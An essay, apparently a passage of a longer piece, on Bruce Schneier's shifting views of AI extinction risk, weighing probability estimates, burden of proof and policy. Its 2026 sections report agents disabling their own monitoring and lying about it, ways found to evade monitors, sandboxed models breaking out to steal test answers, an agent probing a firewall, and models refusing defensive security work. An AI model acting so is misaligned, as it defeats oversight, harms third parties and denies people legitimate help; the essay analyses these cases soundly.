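In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. There is no set of similar past cases to count, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers. Nobody has a theory of AI comparable to the physics that astronomers use to calculate the odds of an asteroid strike. That leaves personal judgment, and a good record of forecasting elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting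 rare and unprecedented events.

*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a weaker version of this objection. It argues that any estimate should start from the base rate of human extinction, which is zero. But any species that calculates this rate for itself will get zero, because it has not yet gone extinct, and every event has a base rate of zero until it first happens. The post does acknowledge that the past is a limited guide.

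There are plenty of estimates. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 5%. When the question specified that this would happen because humans could not control the AI, the median was 10%. The second event is only part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but one would expect a gap like that if many were guessing.

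The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes a tournament in which AI experts debated superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, the superforecasters' was 0.38%, and months of debate hardly narrowed the gap.

The institute later checked some of the tournament's short-term forecasts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI won gold in July 2025. This suggests that both groups underestimated AI progress, but it doesn't show which group is right about extinction. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the long-term risk.

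Even so, these probabilities are much larger than the ones Schneier had in mind. The superforecasters' figure is about 1 in 260, more than a thousand times his figure for baby abductions. Yudkowsky made the general point in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009). Pascal argued that we should believe in God, however unlikely God's existence is, because the possible reward is infinite. Yudkowsky complained that people dismiss arguments as "Pascal's wager" whenever the stakes are huge. He thought the wager fails because the probability is minuscule and because some other god might punish you for believing in the wrong one, not because of the stakes.

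The first fault doesn't apply to an estimate of 3%, or even 0.38%. Spread over the years to 2100, 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is far above the break-even probability in the earlier extinction example. The billion-dollar measure would be worth buying even if the superforecasters' estimate were a thousand times too high.

The second fault does apply to drastic measures, because they may cause other catastrophes. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban enforced by the threat of bombing would halve the risk from AI but add a 0.5% chance of an equally bad nuclear war by 2100. If the risk from AI is 3%, as the experts estimate, the ban removes 1.5 percentage points of risk and adds 0.5, so it is worth having. If the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, the ban removes only 0.19 points and makes things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong here, because the answer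 depends on which group's guess we use.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) reaches a similar practical conclusion. It predicts that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people still in control. If so, drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm by concentrating AI in a few hands. The paper instead recommends resilience, meaning policies that limit the damage when something goes wrong and that make sense whether or not its forecast is right. METR's results don't refute the forecast of slow spread, because a model can improve much faster than hospitals and ministries learn to use it. But resilience is a more convincing plan for disasters that people would survive than for extinction.

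### Who has to justify the change?

When people can't agree on the probabilities, they often argue about who has to prove their case. Schneier's rule is that whoever wants a change should have to justify it. This is easy to apply to an airport scanner but much harder to apply to superintelligence, because building it would change the world more than almost any law could, and banning it would also change what companies are now free to do.

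Leaving the rules alone does not keep the world as it is. If METR's trend continues for another year, models will complete tasks about ten times as long as they do now. Someone who wants to "carry on as before" could mean keeping today's laws, today's AI systems or today's rate of progress, and who counts as proposing a change depends on which they mean.

Thierer puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. His best reason, which comes from Sunstein, is that an innovator can't prove the absence of harm. But critics can't prove in advance that a new kind of catastrophe will happen either. Narayanan and Kapoor give a more principled reason, that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But AI companies may also be imposing a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. Carlo Graziani made much the same complaint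 about the oil companies in 2010.

Societies set the burden of proof case by case. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, but hammer makers do not, even though people have used hammers to kill. Thierer uses the hammer as his example of a risk we adapt to, but agrees that most citizens should not be allowed to own uranium. So he lets the possible harm determine the burden, which returns the argument to how dangerous AI is. Under Schneier's rule, a company that wants to build a superintelligence and a government that wants to stop it should each have to show that the benefits of what it proposes justify the risk.

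### Falling behind

People who oppose restrictions also warn of worst cases. Thierer quotes a scientist at Arizona State University who says that cultures which block technology "will … eventually be dominated by those that embrace it." Thierer also calls a preference for the status quo a recipe for technological and economic stasis. Both claims present a possible bad outcome as certain. Anyone who requires a probability for warnings about superintelligence should also require one for warnings about China.

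Thierer's own concept of "threat inflation" fits the fear of losing an AI race to a rival well. He took the term from foreign policy studies, where scholars used it to explain how the Bush administration built support for the Iraq war. The fear also risks the escalation that Schneier described. If each country assumes the other will build a dangerous AI first, both have a reason to hurry and skimp on safety, which makes a dangerous AI more likely.

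Both fears have some basis. Thierer cites J. Storrs Hall's history of how regulation held back nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation in the United States. A pause by one country might also achieve little if others carried on, making it like the useless comet shield. But both risks have to be estimated. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A six-month delay has drawbacks, but it is far from permanent stagnation.

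Thierer also argues that most nations would never agree to a ban, but his own example, nuclear weapons, is less discouraging. The world's stock fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to under 14,000, and he credits international efforts with some of the reduction, though he says nobody can tell how much. He adds that computer code is harder to control than uranium. That is true, but he also acknowledges that the most powerful systems depend on enormous computing capacity, and the giant data centers that provide it are not easy to hide.

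### The 2026 incidents

Schneier complained that worst-case thinkers substitute imagination for evidence. That complaint now applies less to the claim that capable agents will do things their developers did not intend, which is one part of the case for AI danger. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026. Four days later, OpenAI described two more, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

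Nobody can turn these cases into a probability of extinction, or even a rate of ordinary misbehavior without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. OpenAI also may not have found every case. Getting from a breached data portal to human extinction would take several more steps, and nobody has measured how likely those are. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of these incidents and still consider AI a normal technology, since normal technologies go wrong too.

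The incidents bear more directly on whether people can learn from AI's mistakes in time. Some of the evidence favors Thierer. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how two outside researchers spent three weeks looking for gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its training runs that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. But a false denial makes a mistake harder to find, and the Australian government did not hear about the June breach until September.

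## What does Schneier himself say about AI risk?

Schneier's 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody* is about the dangers of putting computers into everything and connecting them to the internet. He wrote that he was "less worried about AI," and that he thought fear of it reflected our own society more than what was coming. He argued that most of the dangers people expected from intelligent machines already came with simpler ones. For example, someone might hack a driverless car, but they could also hack an ordinary car with an internet connection.

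He also expected plenty of warning. He quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who joked that before any superintelligent, belligerent machines arrive we will meet slightly less intelligent and belligerent ones, and before those some grumpy ones and some annoying ones. Events in 2026 have partly supported this forecast, since badly behaved agents did arrive before catastrophic ones. But early warnings only help people who hear about them. OpenAI's agents were loose on the internet in May, and the company gave its first, incomplete account only at the end of July, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) point out.

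### The extinction statement

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Schneier signed it. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the other signers.

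Two days later, Schneier explained himself in a blog post, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. The headlines had surprised him. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he wrote. He had read the sentence as a comparison that grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, and he thought the world could surely spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics. He admitted that he should have focused on the word "extinction," and added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

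The slip was odd, since the word is the fifth in a 22-word sentence. But his correction matters less for policy than it seems to. Suppose the worst AI could do is kill 100 million people. At $10 million a life, the billion-dollar measure from the earlier example, which halves the risk, breaks even if the yearly probability of that disaster is 1 in 500,000. Someone who rules out extinction can still have good reason to pay for precautions, but no longer has a case for drastic measures that could themselves kill hundreds of millions.

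Schneier doesn't say in the post why he rules it out. The closest he comes is agreeing with Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), a philosopher, an AI researcher and a computer scientist who responded to the statement. They suspected that most signers thought runaway AI was a long way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. If so, harms such as growing inequality and the power that AI gives to governments and companies were more urgent and deserved more weight. They also argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help would probably do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much sooner.

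Urgency is a good reason to deal with one problem first if the other can wait. The argument therefore depends on runaway AI being far off, and it gives no reason to think the danger is unreal. Lazar and colleagues accepted this. They wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation without dominating it, and even recommended the precautionary principle. Schneier, who had linked that principle to worst-case thinking in 2010, didn't quote their recommendation.

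Schneier himself worried about AI and robots that act directly on the physical world and are vulnerable to what security experts call class breaks. A class break is a flaw that lets an attacker defeat every system of one kind at once. A burglar who can pick locks still has to visit each house, but someone who finds a flaw in a self-driving car's software might be able to attack every car that runs it.

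### Doomsayers, reformers and warriors

In September 2023, Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who studies technology and democracy, published *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* in the New York Times. The "doomsayers" fear human extinction. The "reformers" care about harms AI does now, such as racist policing and hiring software that marks down women. The "warriors" talk about national security and losing a race with China. Schneier and Sanders side mostly with the reformers.

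Parts of the essay resemble Schneier's 2010 complaint that worst-case thinking leaves out half of the costs and benefits. Schneier and Sanders write that we shouldn't dismiss "the Hollywood nightmare scenarios out of hand" but must balance them with AI's potential benefits.

Most of the essay, though, is about power and attention. Schneier and Sanders call the doomsayers' talk of hypothetical risks "hype" and worry that it distracts from immediate problems. They also dwell on the doomsayers' rich supporters, including Elon Musk and the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Such backing may be a reason to check the doomsayers' claims carefully, but it doesn't affect how likely extinction is. Their only argument about likelihood is the same as Brooks's, that we will see the danger coming. They also weaken their complaint about distraction by writing that a civilization should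 be able to tackle more than one problem at a time.

They are just as suspicious of the warriors, and think some of them are motivated by money. They argue that the rules that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed would be expensive to follow and would protect big companies from start-ups. They instead propose stronger limits on corporate power and a publicly run AI project to compete with the private ones.

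### The 2025 endorsement

Two years later Schneier endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two leading doomsayers, Yudkowsky and Soares. In his blurb, on the praise page of the book's website, he calls it "sober but highly readable" and says it is about "the very real risks of AI." He adds that both skeptics and believers need to understand the arguments and work for an AI future that does more good than harm.

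This surprised some readers of LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk. One longtime reader of Schneier's blog would have described him as scornful of worries about extinction.

In the blurb, Schneier accepts that the risks are real and that the arguments deserve a hearing, but he doesn't commit himself to the book's conclusion. Soares and Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had stated that conclusion bluntly the month before the book came out, in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which they co-wrote. They wrote there that if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction." Schneier gives no odds and doesn't mention a ban. But he doesn't express any disagreement, unlike Jack Shanahan, a retired general who said in his own blurb that he was skeptical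 that AI was on course to cause extinction.

So the endorsement is compatible with what Schneier wrote in June 2023, if the "very real risks" are on the scale of a pandemic. The word "sober" is harder to reconcile with the Times essay, which ended by complaining of "bombastic nightmare visions." He may have thought this book better argued than the talk he heard in 2023. The endorsement doesn't look like a favor to close friends, since MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* mentions only "some tangential connections" to him.

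### Genies

By 2026 Schneier had actual incidents to write about. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, the computer scientist Barath Raghavan and Schneier (2026) call it "genie behavior" when an AI agent grants a wish as worded and not as meant. One of their examples is an agent that got its user into a full gym class by canceling other people's reservations.

A more serious case began when OpenAI tested how well two of its models could turn security flaws into working attacks. It removed the filters that normally stop the models from attacking anything and cut them off from the internet. The models broke out and then broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers. Schneier discusses the case in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, which Foreign Policy published in July 2026. He explains that OpenAI can now add a rule against stealing answers, but nobody can list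 in advance every rule that people follow without being told, such as not snatching a stranger's cup when a friend asks for coffee.

This is much closer to the doomsayers' argument than anything he wrote in 2023. He now lists the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that consumes the world's resources to make paper clips, as another example of a genie. In the Times essay, he and Sanders used it as a caricature of a start-up's business plan. But Bensinger and colleagues go further, arguing that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals and that this would be lethal. Schneier's genie goes wrong because it misses what its user left unsaid. An AI that understood people better would make fewer such mistakes, but it could still have goals of its own and understand that we would object to them.

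Raghavan and Schneier also propose a "genie coefficient," a measure of how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant. The measure follows Schneier's own advice from 2010, because it would replace a frightening story with a number.

He has been just as strict about other people's stories. In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, Schneier (2026) objects to headlines about an OpenAI agent hacking Australia's health service. According to the investigation he quotes, OpenAI's agents were looking up what the government spent on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. When a firewall blocked them, one agent tested the site for a weakness, and they then fetched the file, which was public, from a different government server. Schneier has a point about the headlines, but an agent that looks for a way to break in when it is blocked is still worrying, and he doesn't deny that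 agents sometimes attack other systems on their own.

It is hard to say how much this worries him. He ends that September post by saying he is "much more worried" about human hackers using AI than about AI acting by itself. But in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, adapted from an August talk, Schneier (2026) says that an AI hacking a system on its own is worse than a person telling it to, "because we might never know it happened." His example is Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to cheat on emissions tests. An AI told to maximize performance and pass the tests might invent the same cheat without telling anyone. Both statements could be true if human hackers are more common and unnoticed AI hacks do more damage each time, but Schneier doesn't estimate the frequency or the damage.

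Schneier says in the talk that none of this needs "a major breakthrough in AI." In 2023 he had agreed that runaway AI would need one. Hacking the tax code is much less drastic than taking over the world, but an AI trying to take over would need to be good at finding ways around rules.

Schneier is firmest about policy. In the Foreign Policy essay he calls pauses, export controls and mandatory kill switches "futile." He argues that most would apply in only one country, and that most wouldn't reach models people run on their own computers. He also thinks any American technical lead is only a few months, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI already gives away its Kimi K3 model. He would rather give defenders the best AI. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to help because of their restrictions on cybersecurity work, so the company had to use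 a Chinese model. This is good evidence that restrictions can hinder defenders, but it doesn't show that every control is futile. Schneier asks others for probabilities but doesn't give one here.

Schneier's main concern now is who controls AI. In *Bruce Schneier*, Bouček (2026) asked him to choose one policy for the whole world, and he answered, "Break up the tech monopolies." In *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good*, posted on November 30, Schneier (2026) blames profit-seeking companies for many of the traits people think are natural to AI, such as flattery. He doesn't mention extinction there.

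### The security mindset

Schneier also gave people who worry about extinction one of their favorite ideas, the security mindset. In a 2008 essay, *The Security Mindset*, he recalled opening an ant farm with a friend. The box held a card to send off for the ants, and the friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address. He wrote that engineers usually think about how to make things work, while security experts think about how to make them fail.

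Yudkowsky built on this in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), an imaginary conversation between a security expert and a philanthropist. An ordinary paranoid thinks of particular attacks and blocks each one. If thieves might steal a file of passwords, he encrypts the file. Someone with the security mindset stores only scrambled versions of the passwords, which are very hard to turn back into the originals. A theft then does much less damage, and the system's safety depends on fewer assumptions.

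He wrote the dialogue as a follow-up to a talk on why it is hard to make AI safe. A powerful AI searches through a huge number of possible actions, so it may find a flaw that nobody would hit by accident. On this view, developers should try hard to break a safety plan before relying on it, and shouldn't feel safe just because they have patched every failure they could imagine.

One objection is that a model in training is not under attack, unlike a bank's software, which thieves are always probing. The model has no enemy inside it unless training creates one. In a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that machine learning is not much like computer security. Neural networks are robust, for instance. A language model will still mostly work after engineers swap two neighboring layers, which is not true of a computer whose parts are swapped.

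Pope's example shows that networks survive arbitrary damage. It is weaker evidence about what happens when something searches for a weak point, as OpenAI's own models did in their sandbox, without any outside attacker. The case isn't typical, because OpenAI had told the models to hack and had switched off the filters. But it does show that an AI can become the attacker without hating its makers, because breaking out leads to a better score.

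The security mindset differs from the worst-case thinking Schneier attacked in 2010, though both start with someone imagining how things could go wrong. Yudkowsky's ordinary paranoid has a lot in common with the airport officials who met each new plot with a new rule. Yudkowsky and Schneier both prefer defenses that work even if nobody has guessed the attack.

The 2010 essay is about how to respond once someone has found a way a plan could fail. The security mindset can show that a plan has a flaw, but not how likely the flaw is to cause harm or whether fixing it is worthwhile. Those questions hardly matter for passwords, where the fix is easy, but they matter a great deal if the proposed fix is a worldwide ban.

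Yudkowsky also doesn't demand the proof of zero risk that Schneier rejected. Cryptographers wait to adopt a new cipher until other experts have tried and failed to break it, but they don't require proof that it's unbreakable. If it does break, they keep using an older one. AI has no such safe fallback because a ban or a pause can fail too, so those plans need the same search for flaws. Schneier did this for AI controls in Foreign Policy by listing ways around them. He was less critical of his own plan to give defenders the most capable models available, although he calls those models genies in the same essay.
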